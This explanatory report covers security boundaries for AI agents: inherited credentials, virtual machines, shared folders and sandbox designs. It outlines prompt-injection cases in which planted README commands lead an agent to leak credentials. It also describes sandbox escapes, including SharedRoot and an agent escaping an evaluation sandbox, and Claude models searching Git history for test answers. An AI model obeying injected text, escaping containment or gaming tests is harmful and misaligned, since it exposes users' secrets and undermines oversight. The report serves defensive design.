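# Security boundaries for AI agents with inherited credentials and file access

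## What a virtual machine isolates and what a process inherits

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model outputs a request to read a file, run a command or call an online service. A surrounding program, the agent loop, executes the request or passes it on for execution, then returns the result so that the model can select its next step. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) adopts Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". People use agents to write software, configure computers and manage calendars.

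An agent that executes commands usually inherits the files, keys and permissions of the person or service that launched it. A common precaution is to run the commands inside a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, which separates the agent's code from the real computer. However, the virtual machine does not limit what the agent does to folders the real computer shares with it, or what the agent can do in an online service with a valid key. Containing the agent therefore also requires deciding which folders, keys and network connections it can use.

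### Processes, kernels and virtual machines

A process is a running program. The kernel is the core of the operating system and directly controls the hardware. A process can compute freely within its own memory, but it must make a request to the kernel to open a file, start another program or send anything over a network. The kernel applies its permission rules before it acts on the request.

A virtual machine runs its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor gives the system inside the virtual machine (the guest) a share of the physical computer's (the host's) memory and devices, presented as a whole computer. A process in the guest sends its requests to the guest's kernel, which has no record of the host's files or running programs. An intruder with full administrative control of the guest, known as guest root, controls the guest's kernel but must still get past the hypervisor to reach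 the host. Ordinary containers, a lighter kind of sandbox, share the host's kernel and lack this extra layer.

Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, uses a virtual machine. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes this machine as having its own Linux kernel, filesystem and process table, which is the kernel's list of what is running. The guest can see only two of the host's folders, a workspace folder that the user picks and a settings folder. Both are mounts, which are host folders made visible inside the guest. The designers made this opening in the boundary deliberately, because the agent needs access to the files it works on.

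### What a process receives from its parent

On Linux and similar systems, one process starts another by copying itself, and the copy then usually loads a different program. When a developer types the command that starts an agent, the shell (the program that reads typed commands) copies itself, and the copy loads the agent. The agent starts a test suite in the same way.

According to the Linux manual's *credentials(7)* page, a child process receives copies of its parent's user and group IDs, the numbers the kernel uses to decide which files and shared resources a process may access. Loading a new program doesn't change the real user ID, although some programs run with a different effective user ID. The kernel has no separate ID for an agent, so it finds the developer's ID on the process and applies the developer's permissions.

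The child also gets a copy of the parent's environment, a list of text settings in the form name=value, according to the Linux manual's *environ(7)* page. Developers often keep secret keys in these settings because other programs look for them there, and any command the agent runs can read those keys.

A child process also inherits open files and connections. A process refers to each by a small number called a file descriptor, and the Linux manual's *fork(2)* page specifies that parent and child share even the current position in an open file. The kernel normally checks permission when a process opens a file, so a child can use an inherited file that it could not have opened itself. Descriptors stay open when the child loads a new program unless they have been marked to close, and not all programmers mark them.

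Inheriting the user's identity is useful, since a text editor could not save a developer's files without it. This works fairly well because people choose the programs they start, and those programs do roughly what they were written to do. But an agent writes its commands as it works, partly based on text it has just read.

The host kernel's rules apply only on the host. An online service relies on a credential, which here means a secret, such as a password, key or token, that the service accepts as proof of who is asking. (The Linux manual uses the same word for the ID numbers.) Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. A request made with one doesn't necessarily show whether it came from the developer's keyboard, the agent, or a virtual machine running the agent.

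### Authority and least privilege

Authority is the set of effects that a program can cause, directly or through other programs and services. It is broader than permission. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as permission to read. A process without permission to write to a company's database still has authority over it if it can start a script that writes there. Inherited authority is the authority a process holds because of who or what started it, whether or not its task requires it.

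Authority is ambient when the system applies it to every request automatically, without the process naming which permission it relies on. *Security Like It's 1977*, a blog post by the security vendor Semgrep, credits the term to Mark Miller and Dean Tribble. Access control lists, which record who may use each object, commonly work this way. The kernel looks up the user and allows or denies the request. The main alternative is the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary describes as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use the object named on it.

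*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) disputes the belief that access-list and capability systems are formally equivalent. One difference, it argues, is that access-list systems cannot delegate to a new process only the privileges it needs, which matters directly for agents. Sandboxes partly make up for this, but somebody has to add them.

The standard for judging all this is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder ask that every program and every user operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", on a page that Levchenko (2017) reproduces for students in *Principles*. They argue that limiting privileges reduces the damage from an accident or error, gives privileged programs fewer chances to interfere with one another, and leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse.

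Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults explains why inherited authority is awkward to manage. They recommend that a system start with no access and grant exceptions, so that if the designer forgets one, a legitimate request fails and somebody soon notices. A process that inherits authority starts with everything its parent had, and people must remember what to remove. A forgotten cloud key in the environment produces no error message and may stay there for years.

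### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story about a program that did damage without having a bug in the usual sense. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept its compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) in a directory named SYSX. The company gave the compiler a licence to write in that directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file, which was also in SYSX. Because the compiler's licence covered the whole directory, the operating system let it write debugging output over the company's billing information.

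Hardy finds a problem with each of the obvious repairs. The compiler cannot refuse files in other directories, because users have good reasons to name them. It cannot refuse everything in SYSX, because somebody with legitimate access might want output there. Checking for the billing file by name would protect only that file. The output code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the compiler received the licence.

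Hardy argues that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and could not specify which one applied to a given write. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon proved to need more than two. Hardy's remedy is the capability, a ticket that grants access to a file. The user gives the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a name, so a user without a ticket for the billing file cannot make the compiler write to it.

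An agent that reads untrusted text is a deputy of this kind. It holds the developer's authority, and a stranger without that authority can write a sentence in a file the agent will open. If the agent treats that sentence as an instruction, the stranger has carried out a prompt injection. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) builds on this situation a threat model in which the agent is benign but fallible, the infrastructure works as designed, and the attacker controls only some of the text. In the paper's coding scenario, the attacker puts suggested shell commands in a repository's README file. The agent runs them as part of its analysis, the commands inherit the credentials in the environment, and outbound requests transmit those credentials.

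Goel also tried a version of this on an agent built with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and five tools. He ran four scenarios, ten times each without defences and ten times with them. Without defences, the agent went beyond its task in 90% of the runs with instructions planted in repository files and in all of the runs that tested access to secrets in environment variables. Ten runs per condition is very few, and Goel designed both the traps and the agent, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a newer model would fail in ordinary use. The more useful finding is that the agent got at the secrets with its normal tools, without any software malfunctioning.

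An agent's situation closely resembles that of the compiler in Hardy's case, but the agent is worse off. Tymshare's compiler received the file name as a separate argument, so a designer could tell which input came from the user. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents in the style of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on its user's own machine, and found that all four put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context, the text the model works from. They excluded coding agents from the study on the ground that these run in more tightly controlled environments, but a coding agent also reads its user's request and the contents of a repository through the same model. Capabilities would therefore help an agent less than they helped the compiler. They would keep it away from objects for which it holds no capability, but a persuasive README could still lead it to misuse the capabilities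 it has.

### Isolation and authorization in one ordinary task

A virtual machine provides isolation, which limits the machine resources that code can touch. Authorization limits what other systems will do for that code, and the owner of each service decides this, mostly by looking at credentials. Saltzer and Schroeder use the term "complete isolation" only for compartments between which no information or control can flow. An agent with a mounted folder and a network connection is far from completely isolated. Its user wants something closer to what Saltzer and Schroeder call confinement, in which a borrowed program can use data but cannot release it.

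In an ordinary hypothetical case, a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test and open a pull request (a proposal to merge a change into a shared code repository on GitHub). The developer's account holds the repository, other private files, keys to a cloud provider, a model API key (which charges use of the language model to the developer) and a GitHub token valid for 90 days on 40 repositories. It also has a connection to an SSH agent, a small helper program (unrelated to AI) that holds the developer's login keys and uses them on behalf of any program that connects to it.

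| In the developer's account | What the task needs | What the process inherits |
|---|---|---|
| The repository | Read and write access | Read and write access |
| Other private files | Nothing | Whatever the account can read or change |
| Cloud keys | Nothing | Every action the keys permit |
| SSH agent connection | Nothing, if GitHub accepts the token | Logins to every server that accepts the developer's keys |
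| Model API key | Model calls by the agent loop, none by the tests | Model calls by any command, at the developer's expense |
| GitHub token | One branch and one pull request in one repository | The token's permitted actions in 40 repositories for 90 days |
| Network connection | GitHub, the model provider, perhaps a source of software packages | Every address the computer can reach |

If the job takes an hour, it needs access to one repository for one hour, but the token covers 40 repositories for 2,160 hours, or 86,400 repository-hours. This figure shows how far the token's access exceeds what the job needs, but it only loosely measures danger because it counts every repository as equally sensitive, which they never are.

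The middle column is harder to fill in beforehand than it looks, because the test may depend on a package that nobody has downloaded yet or on a configuration file outside the repository. Goel treats this as part of the problem, since it is difficult to reduce an agent's authority without stopping it from doing its job, and a coding agent needs a shell for much of its work.

### The four parts of an agent's reach

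An agent's reach, the whole set of effects it can bring about, is the union of four sets:

R = B ∪ F ∪ C ∪ S

B contains the memory, disk and processes inside the boundary, which the agent's code can touch directly. F contains effects through shared files, including anything a program outside the boundary does because of what the agent wrote. C contains the effects that the agent's credentials permit. S contains the effects available through reachable services beyond those that the agent's own credentials unlock, such as through an internal site that trusts every request from the office network or a public server that accepts uploads from anyone. The sets may overlap, and an effect is within reach if it belongs to any of them.

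Suppose the developer now moves the agent's commands into a virtual machine, mounts the repository as a writable folder, copies in the environment variables and leaves the network open. B becomes much smaller because the other private files are not in the virtual machine. The SSH connection also disappears unless someone forwards it. F still includes every change to the repository and whatever happens when the developer's own programs later run the changed files on the host. C still includes the cloud keys and the 40 repositories, and S is about as large as before. Since R is a union, it is at least as large as its largest part, and shrinking B does not shrink C.

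The parts can also enlarge one another. A key left in a mounted folder adds to C as soon as the agent reads it. A token that can start an automated build lets the agent use the build system's permissions, which Goel calls privilege amplification. He lists composition as a separate risk because a sequence of tool calls can do harm even when each call is safe on its own. A complete inventory therefore has to follow these chains until they reveal no further access, which could take a long time for a developer's account with several years of accumulated keys.

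An agent's reach determines its blast radius, the most damage that one compromised or mistaken agent can do, whatever the cause. Anthropic lists careless or malicious users, misbehaving models and outside attackers as separate sources of risk, and observes that credentials which never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it in any of these cases. Its design for Cowork restricts all four parts of the agent's reach. Code runs under a separate kernel, the user chooses the mounted folder, credentials stay in the host's keychain, and a list of approved destinations limits outgoing network traffic. The list permitted more than Anthropic had intended, and the company now suggests treating approval of a destination as granting access to every function the agent can reach there.

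## How the virtual machine boundary works and where it stops

### One write to a virtual disk

Suppose that an agent runs a test in a virtual machine, and the test saves a log file on the guest's own disk.

The test sends a request, known as a system call, to the guest's kernel, which applies its permission rules without involving the hypervisor. Modern processors run guest code directly, in a restricted state called guest mode, so most of it runs at close to normal speed.

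Guest mode also limits the memory that the guest can reach. Every kernel keeps tables that translate the addresses programs use into locations in physical memory. For a guest, the processor translates each result again through a table that only the hypervisor can change. The guest's root user can rewrite the guest kernel's tables, but those changes can't give it access to memory that the hypervisor's table leaves out.

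Once the guest's kernel has approved the write, it works out which disk blocks will hold the log and passes them to the virtual disk's driver. The driver puts a request in memory that the guest shares with the hypervisor, then signals the device. The signal usually causes a VM exit, in which the processor leaves guest mode and runs the hypervisor's code. The hypervisor reads the request, checks that the blocks lie within the virtual disk, and writes the data to the host file that serves as the disk. On Linux, several programs share this work. *Coding Agents in KVM* (Nagashima, 2026) describes KVM as the part of the Linux kernel that provides hardware-assisted virtualization, QEMU as the program that supplies the virtual hardware, and libvirt as the software that manages each machine's configuration, storage and networking.

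The request that reaches the hypervisor contains block positions and data, but no file name or user ID. The hypervisor therefore cannot distinguish a log from a password file, and it does not rely on the guest kernel's permission check. It only has to keep the write inside the virtual disk, which is a much simpler rule to enforce correctly. An intruder with guest root can still send malformed requests to try to exploit bugs in the code behind a virtual device, so a guest with fewer devices gives the intruder fewer ways to escape. Nagashima lists such bugs as a remaining risk, along with side channels, which leak information through shared hardware.

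The host can share a folder with the guest through a virtual device. When the guest requests an operation on a file in that folder, a program on the host performs it on the host's real file. A virtual network card passes on whatever the guest sends unless a rule outside the guest blocks it. The guest can therefore reach shared host files and the network without escaping the virtual machine.

### What each kind of sandbox shares with the host

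Other sandboxes don't use a virtual machine. The blog post *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* compares them by how much complicated state they share with the host. The lightest kind, an operating-system sandbox, runs an ordinary process under extra rules. For example, Anthropic's sandbox runtime uses bubblewrap on Linux and sandbox-exec on macOS to restrict which file paths the process can access, and routes network traffic through a proxy that allows only listed domains.

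According to course slides from UT Austin, a container uses namespaces to limit what a job can see, cgroups to limit the resources it can consume, and seccomp to limit the system calls it can make. The container still shares the host's kernel, including its network code, file caches and memory management, so a flaw in how the kernel reads network packets affects every container on the machine.

Google's gVisor puts a separate kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the sandboxed code and the host. The code sends its requests to gVisor, which sends a much smaller range of requests to the host's kernel. A microVM has its own complete kernel but few virtual devices. A full virtual machine imitates a whole computer, sometimes including a desktop.

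| Type | Kernel that serves the agent's code | What remains shared with the host | Approximate start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | The host's | The whole kernel, plus permitted files | 6 ms (Sandlock), 30 ms (bubblewrap) |
| Container | The host's | The whole kernel, plus mounts | 300 ms (Docker without root) |
| gVisor | A kernel that runs as a program | The few kernel functions gVisor uses, plus mounts | 200 ms |
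| MicroVM | Its own | The hypervisor and a few virtual devices, plus mounts | 100 ms (Firecracker) |
| Full virtual machine | Its own | The hypervisor and more virtual devices, plus mounts | The boot time of a whole operating system |

The figures in milliseconds come from a table in *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026). Wang and Zheng report timing only their own tool and Docker, so the other values are rough. In *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026), Docker quotes a boot time of 125 milliseconds and less than 5 MB of memory overhead for Firecracker, the microVM software behind Amazon's Lambda service. Docker's own microVMs use different software, with different boot times and memory overhead. Programs inside the virtual machine also need memory, usually far more than the overhead. Pluto Security, a vendor that examined Cowork's disk image and logs, found a virtual machine with four processor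 cores and 4 GB of memory.

A running virtual machine loses little speed. Nagashima cites studies in which KVM reached 95.9% of native speed when compiling the Linux kernel and added 6% overhead on a set of scientific computing benchmarks. In Docker's test, building a website took 1 minute 45 seconds on the host and 1 minute 29 seconds in the microVM. The tester attributed the difference to noise.

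SandboxEscapeBench, published in March 2026, tests whether language models can break out of containers. In July, an OpenAI agent system escaped a real evaluation sandbox through a chain of vulnerabilities, as Prasakis (2026) recounts in *SideKernel*.

Running the agent on a separate physical computer would remove the hypervisor as an escape route. Nagashima considers this a credible choice for people with spare hardware, but points out that it doesn't restrict what the agent does over the network or protect the secrets people give it.

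### Isolation without a virtual machine

Wang and Zheng argue that containers and microVMs fit a developer's own computer poorly. An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, and the developer notices a delay before each one. At 30 commands a minute, a 300-millisecond start-up time adds 9 seconds of delay per minute, while Sandlock's 6 milliseconds adds less than a fifth of a second.

Sandlock runs each command as an ordinary Linux process and needs no administrator rights. It uses Landlock and seccomp to have the host's Linux kernel enforce every rule that a developer can set in advance, such as which folders a command may read. A supervisor outside the sandbox handles decisions that depend on what the command does, such as which address it tries to contact. The supervisor can also hold file changes in a separate layer until the developer keeps or discards them. Developers can join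 commands into a pipeline in which one command reads private data without a network connection, and another uses the network but receives only what comes through the pipe.

In Wang and Zheng's tests, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to start-up, and the Redis database ran as fast inside it as with no sandbox. Ten checks of the rules, such as refusing a read outside the permitted folders, all gave the intended result. These checks, run by the tool's developers, show that it works in ordinary cases, but not that it would resist a capable attacker. Sandlock also depends on the host's kernel being secure, so an exploitable kernel flaw could defeat it. Wang and Zheng recommend microVMs when one machine runs hostile workloads from different customers.

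Speed is a weak argument for Sandlock when a virtual machine can stay open for a whole session, because the machine starts only once. Docker reports that the overhead disappears in sessions of a few hours but adds up when short tasks start dozens of sandboxes a minute. A better argument for Sandlock is that its rules are more precise. It can give a package installer network access and then withdraw that access before the tests run, whereas a virtual machine with an open network connection makes it available to every command. A developer could run Sandlock inside a virtual machine to get both kinds of protection, but Sandlock's rules would then depend on the virtual machine's kernel.

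### Rules inside the guest and rules outside it

Anyone with guest root can reconfigure or replace the software inside the guest, including its firewall, user accounts, system-call filters and logs. Rules applied by this software therefore last only until someone gains guest root. Guest root does not give access to rules the host applies, such as the list of mounted folders or a filter on the host that all guest traffic must pass through.

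Nagashima's KVM-Agent, described in a November 2026 paper, gives coding agents an Ubuntu virtual machine and an account that can become root without a password, because they may need to install compilers or repair the system. Nagashima designed it on the assumption that this virtual machine, the guest, may be fully compromised. Any command may run in the guest, even as root, and the threat model treats the projects, login sessions and credentials there as exposed. It trusts the user, the physical machine and its firmware, the host's kernel, the virtualization software and the administration tools.

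KVM-Agent's guest has a firewall that blocks connections to other devices on the local network by default. The firewall can prevent accidents, but an agent with root can switch it off, so Nagashima recommends that users set any network limit outside the guest if it must survive a compromise. Users must set up that limit themselves because KVM-Agent leaves internet access on.

Other parts of the design follow from the same assumption. KVM-Agent mounts no host folders, connects no physical devices to the guest, and keeps each machine's recovery key on the host. Nagashima recommends at least one virtual machine per project, so that a compromise exposes only that project, but the software does not enforce this separation. After a suspected compromise, the user has to revoke the guest's credentials as well as delete the machine, because a stolen token keeps working after the machine is gone. Nagashima's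 team has used KVM-Agent in four projects but leaves testing its controls under full guest compromise to future work, so the paper offers a reasoned design but no evidence of how it performs under attack.

Docker also gives the agent administrator (root) rights inside its microVM and relies on the hypervisor to isolate it, according to *Isolation layers*. A proxy on the host applies the network policy. Each microVM contains its own Docker Engine, the service that builds and runs containers, because access to the host's engine would give the agent full access to the user's environment.

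Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork's virtual machine. Two operate outside the guest's kernel and would still work if an intruder gained root access in the guest. The guest applies the other four, which Anthropic deliberately kept minimal because the outer layers provide most of the isolation. Consistent with this account, Pluto Security found a background service running as root, no firewall rules in the guest and no custom profiles for AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts individual programs.

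An estimate of Cowork's blast radius should therefore count only the two outer mechanisms, and even those can permit too much. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* describes the SharedRoot attack of July 2026, in which researchers at Accomplish AI used a Linux kernel flaw to gain root access in the guest, then read files across the Mac through a writable mount that exposed the entire host.

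### Where the agent loop runs

A virtual machine confines only the code that runs inside it, and some of an agent's tools may run outside it. Anthropic's May 2026 account describes three products with different arrangements. On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, code runs in a gVisor container on the company's servers. The container's files last for one session, and the code cannot reach the user's own files.

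Claude Code, a coding agent, runs on the developer's computer. It originally asked for approval before each write, shell command or network connection, but users grew tired of the prompts within weeks. Anthropic added an operating-system sandbox that allows reading, limits writing to the workspace and blocks the network by default, which reduced the number of prompts by 84%. Anthropic does not expect Cowork's users to judge shell commands, so Cowork's virtual machine sets limits that do not depend on users' answers to approval prompts.

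Cowork originally ran the agent loop inside the guest as well. Claude ran as an ordinary Linux user, and no program outside the guest had the authority to grant it an exception. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether the sandbox applies. That process is a possible confused deputy, because a persuasive injected prompt or a careless approval can get it to run a command without the sandbox.

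Anthropic later moved Cowork's loop to the host because any failure while the virtual machine was starting made the whole product unusable. Now, if the virtual machine is unavailable, Claude can still answer the user and help find the fault. File and web tools also keep working, and only shell commands and other code execution stop, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*.

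Anthropic also moved local tool servers to the host. These servers give an agent extra functions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to language models. They were harder to audit inside the guest, and virtual machine updates could break them. Servers that work with other local programs, such as databases, had to run on the host anyway. Anthropic now treats local tool servers like any other software a user might install, and companies can disable them on the computers they manage.

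Anthropic considers the security impact of moving the loop minimal because the virtual machine still restricts the code the agent executes. This is fair for shell commands, but Cowork's built-in file tools and web fetches now also run directly on the user's computer. Anthropic applies separate controls to these tools, including approval prompts, administrator policies for each tool, and a network allowlist.

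Suppose that a document contains an injected instruction to read the user's SSH key. If the agent loop runs in the guest and only the workspace is mounted, the file tool cannot reach the key. When the loop runs on the host, the key is on the same computer, so the desktop application must refuse the request. An error in the application's path check could then expose the key even if the virtual machine works correctly. Moving the loop to the host makes Cowork more reliable, but it gives the application's permission code more to protect.

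Other products also isolate some tools and run others on the host. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, and file tools, tool servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) run directly on the host unless the user runs the whole program in a container or virtual machine. In Docker Sandboxes, local tool servers that the user registers through Docker's gateway run on the host, and any that start containers use the host's Docker Engine. Buyers therefore have to check which tools run inside the virtual machine, even when the agent does.

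By late November 2026, Anthropic could also run Cowork tasks on its own servers, and its newest interface offered no local option, according to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*. Running a task there keeps its code off the user's computer, but the task can still use local folders and tool servers while the desktop application is open and connected.

### What host monitoring cannot inspect

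Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors the programs, files and connections on each computer for signs of an attack. EDR software normally gets this information from the host's operating system, which has no record of the processes inside a guest. Cowork's virtual machine therefore appears as a single hypervisor process, with its contents hidden. A security team might detect that this process used the network but could not tell from the host which command in the guest did so.

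Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. According to a June 2026 copy of its architecture overview, audit logs and the Compliance API, a service for retrieving company records, do not include Cowork activity. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* reports that enterprise administrators can now read transcripts of local sessions through that API, so Anthropic may have added this access later.

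Transcripts can record the command an agent requested and the output it received, but they may miss much of what the command did. An installation script could read a dozen files without listing any of them in its output. Logs inside the guest could record those reads, but guest root can erase or falsify the logs, as Nagashima warns. Logs from a proxy on the host are harder to tamper with from the guest, but they cover only network traffic.

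### SideKernel and the use of sandboxes

Before building SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for coding agents on macOS, Prasakis ran an informal online survey to learn why people avoid sandboxes. Of 80 respondents, 68 used coding agents, and 26 of those (38.2%) currently ran them in a sandbox. Another 7 had stopped using one, and 35 had never used one. Asked why, 21 of those 35 said they had never considered it.

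Prasakis recruited respondents through professional contacts, a start-up community in Zurich and student forums at Georgia Tech. A third of the agent users worked in security, so Prasakis expects a considerably lower share of sandbox users in the wider population. However, the survey may have missed some sandboxes, because seven of the people who said they had never used one explained that the sandbox built into their coding agent was sufficient. If all seven had it switched on, 33 of the 68, or 49%, were using some form of sandbox. The sample is too small and unusual for either percentage to be a good estimate for developers in general.

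Of the 33 current and former users, 8 had trouble with network connections, 8 had to set up their tools and logins from scratch, and 7 found it hard or slow to share files with the host. Prasakis designed SideKernel, described in an October 2026 paper, around these complaints. One command uses Apple's virtualization software to start a new microVM with a small Linux kernel and mounts the current folder in it. A proxy on the host supplies the agent's credentials.

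Like KVM-Agent, SideKernel treats the agent as an adversary with full privileges in the guest, but Prasakis accepts some risks for convenience. When a program in the guest opens a network port, SideKernel automatically makes it available on the host, where a malicious agent could use it to expose a harmful service. The user can block all outside traffic except connections to Anthropic's model service, and restoring the blocked traffic requires the user's explicit approval. SideKernel cannot yet allow other chosen destinations while blocking everything else.

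Prasakis compared SideKernel with similar products using 23 tests, each checking whether a sandbox had a built-in way to do a particular task. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes passed 19 each, and three other products passed 12 each. SideKernel passed 8 of the 9 file-sharing tests and 3 of the 5 network tests, while Docker passed 6 and 5. Prasakis developed SideKernel and was the only evaluator, and nobody has formally reviewed its security. The tests cover convenience features, so the scores don't measure how hard it would be to escape from a sandbox.

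KVM-Agent and SideKernel assume an equally hostile guest but handle the user's files in opposite ways. Nagashima mounts no host folder and quarantines files on the host after retrieving them from the guest. Prasakis mounts the current folder because users expect a coding agent to have the same access it has when it runs directly on the host. Prasakis accepts that the agent may read, edit or destroy anything in that folder.

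## Shared folders and mounted repositories

The harm a hostile guest can do through a mounted folder depends on which folder the developer shares, which mode it is shared in, and how carefully host programs handle paths the guest can influence.

### From a guest request to a host file

Virtio-fs is a common way to share a folder with a Linux virtual machine. Like a virtual disk, it passes requests through shared memory, but each request describes a file operation, such as looking up a file by name, opening it or writing to it.

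Suppose a test in the guest opens a settings file in a mounted repository. The test makes a system call, and the guest's kernel determines that the path leads into a virtio-fs mount. Its driver looks up the path one name at a time and sends the host a request to open the file. On the host, a program called a file server takes each request and makes a matching system call on the real file. The host's kernel checks permissions, carries out the operation and returns the result to the file server, which passes it back to the guest. The test receives the file's contents as it would from a local disk.

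The host's kernel checks the file server's permissions, because it has no record of the test, the agent or the guest's users. On Linux hosts the file server is often virtiofsd. If an administrator starts it as root, it gives up most special privileges but can still bypass ordinary file permissions, because it has to handle files that belong to any user. To limit that power, it makes the shared folder the root of its own filesystem, so it has no path to the rest of the disk. An ordinary user can also start virtiofsd, which then has only that user's permissions. One setting maps every user in the guest, including root, to a single user on the host. A developer who runs virtiofsd this way gives guest root the developer's access to the shared folder, but not root access to the host.

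The file server is a deputy in Hardy's sense, since it uses the developer's authority to serve a guest that may be hostile. This is safe only if the host enforces the developer's choices. When virtiofsd is set to read-only, it refuses writes on the host, where guest root cannot change the rule. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, reports that Docker Sandboxes applied the read-only rule only inside the guest for folders that users attached to a running sandbox. A program could still write to such a folder through another path, even without guest root.

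### The width of the share

As long as the hypervisor and the file server work as intended, the host files that a guest can reach through the share are

E = D ∩ P

D is the set of files in the shared folders, and P is the set of files the file server has permission to use. The formula leaves out the strength of the hypervisor because a stronger hypervisor only makes it harder to reach files outside E. The file server will still perform any permitted operation on files in E.

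If the developer mounts one repository, E is that repository, but mounting the home folder adds the SSH keys, the cloud keys saved on disk and every other project there, even though the virtual machine is unchanged. Docker's command for starting a sandbox mounts the current directory unless the user names another, so a developer who runs it from the home folder could share the whole folder by accident.

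Anthropic advises administrators to approve working folders such as Documents/Claude rather than the home folder, which holds SSH keys and shell startup files (scripts that run whenever the user opens a terminal). In Cowork, making the home folder read-only would protect the startup files from changes but wouldn't protect the keys, because every mode permits reading. The read-only setting also doesn't apply to coding sessions in the same desktop application.

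D must also include any files the agent's tools on the host can reach. On Windows, for example, Cowork's virtual machine does not mount removable drives, so shell commands cannot read a USB stick. But once the user attaches a folder on the stick, the agent's file tools can read that folder.

### Five ways to hand over a repository

Docker Sandboxes can mount a repository as writable, mount it read-only while giving the agent a private copy, or mount nothing. Folders in Anthropic's Cowork can be read-only, writable, or writable without deletion.

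| Arrangement | What the agent can read | What it can alter | What it can destroy | How work returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mount | Whatever someone copies or downloads into the guest | That copy | That copy | A push to GitHub or a copy out of the guest |
| Read-only mount | The whole folder | Nothing in the folder | Nothing in the folder | From the guest's own disk, by push or copy |
| Private clone of a read-only repository | The whole folder and the clone | The clone | The clone | The developer fetches the agent's commits and merges them |
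| Writable mount without deletion | The whole folder | The whole folder | The contents of files, by overwriting them | Immediately |
| Writable mount | The whole folder | The whole folder | The whole folder | Immediately |

A developer might want an agent to fix a failing test and open a pull request. The repository folder might contain a .env file with a database password, which the developer has told Git, the program that records the repository's history, to ignore. A colleague might also have committed a cloud key by mistake and deleted it the next day. Git keeps every committed version, so the key would still be in the repository's hidden .git folder, and it might still work.

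Without a workspace mount, the agent downloads the repository from GitHub. The download omits .env, which Git never recorded, but includes the old cloud key in the Git history. A shallow clone, which downloads only the latest version, would leave out that history, but an agent with a valid GitHub token could still fetch it. If the test needs the database, the developer has to supply a password, preferably one for a test database. The agent's files last until the developer deletes the sandbox, which also destroys any work that nobody has pushed or copied out. Even without a workspace mount, the sandbox may receive other host folders, since Docker can share a store of agent skills (reusable instructions and scripts) with it.

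A read-only mount suits an agent that only has to explain why the test fails. To repair the code, the agent must copy it to the guest's disk and work there. The agent can read both secrets from the mount and, if it has an open network connection, send them elsewhere.

Docker's clone mode automates this copying. It mounts the whole repository folder read-only, so even guest root cannot alter the original through the mount. The agent edits and commits in a private clone inside the guest. The sandbox exposes this clone as a Git remote, a source from which the developer can fetch commits. Fetched commits do not change the developer's working files until the developer merges them or checks them out.

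Clone mode does much less for secrecy. The private clone omits .env, but Docker warns that the agent can still read the file through the read-only mount. The agent could presumably also read a token saved in the repository's own Git settings file, although Docker says that credentials there stay on the host. The clone has separate settings, but the original settings file is inside the mounted folder. A developer who wants to keep these secrets from the agent could make a fresh shallow clone in an empty folder and mount that folder instead. It would contain neither .env nor the old key, and no token unless the developer saved one in its settings.

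A mount that allows writing but not deletion can stop a careless clean-up command from emptying a folder. It must still allow overwriting so that files can be edited, which means an agent could erase the text of a contract without deleting the file. This mode suits document folders better than repositories, because Git routinely removes files when a developer switches branches.

When an agent corrects a test in an ordinary writable mount, the change appears in the developer's editor as soon as the agent saves it. The agent can just as quickly erase the developer's uncommitted work or the .git folder, which contains the local history. The copy on GitHub would survive unless the agent's token also allowed it to damage that copy. Docker advises users to review the files an agent has changed as they would a pull request from an untrusted contributor, partly because programs on the host will later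 execute some of them.

Agents may find secrets in old commits. Anthropic reports that Claude models have searched Git history for the answers to a coding test. They were trying to complete a task, and no attacker was directing them. An agent looking for a working database password might search the same places.

Clone mode or a mounted fresh clone fits the example best, since the task should end in a separate branch and a pull request. The developer has to fetch the result and loses the convenience of watching edits appear. The agent's clone also starts without the developer's uncommitted changes. These drawbacks are minor for one test, but they add up when a developer and an agent edit the same files all day. Several people in Prasakis's survey already found file sharing slow or hard. Many developers will therefore probably keep using writable mounts.

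### Links and the gap between check and use

All these arrangements rely on paths inside the shared folder leading to files inside it, but a symbolic link can lead outside. A symbolic link is a small file that contains the path of another file or folder, and a program that opens the link normally gets the target. If a link in the repository points to the developer's SSH key folder, the path to a key through that link begins with the name of the repository, so a check that only compares the text of the path with the permitted folder will approve it.

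The program first has to resolve the path by following every link and every "go up one folder" step to find the real location. It can then compare that location with the permitted folder. Anthropic describes this order as essential in Cowork, and its folder allowlist also checks the resolved path.

The danger of a symbolic link in a shared folder depends on whether the guest or the host follows it. When a shell command in the guest opens a link in a virtio-fs mount, the guest's kernel looks up the target in the guest's filesystem, which doesn't contain the developer's keys. A program on the host that follows the same link reaches the real keys. This can happen with file tools that run on the host, a badly designed file server, or a command that copies files out of the guest.

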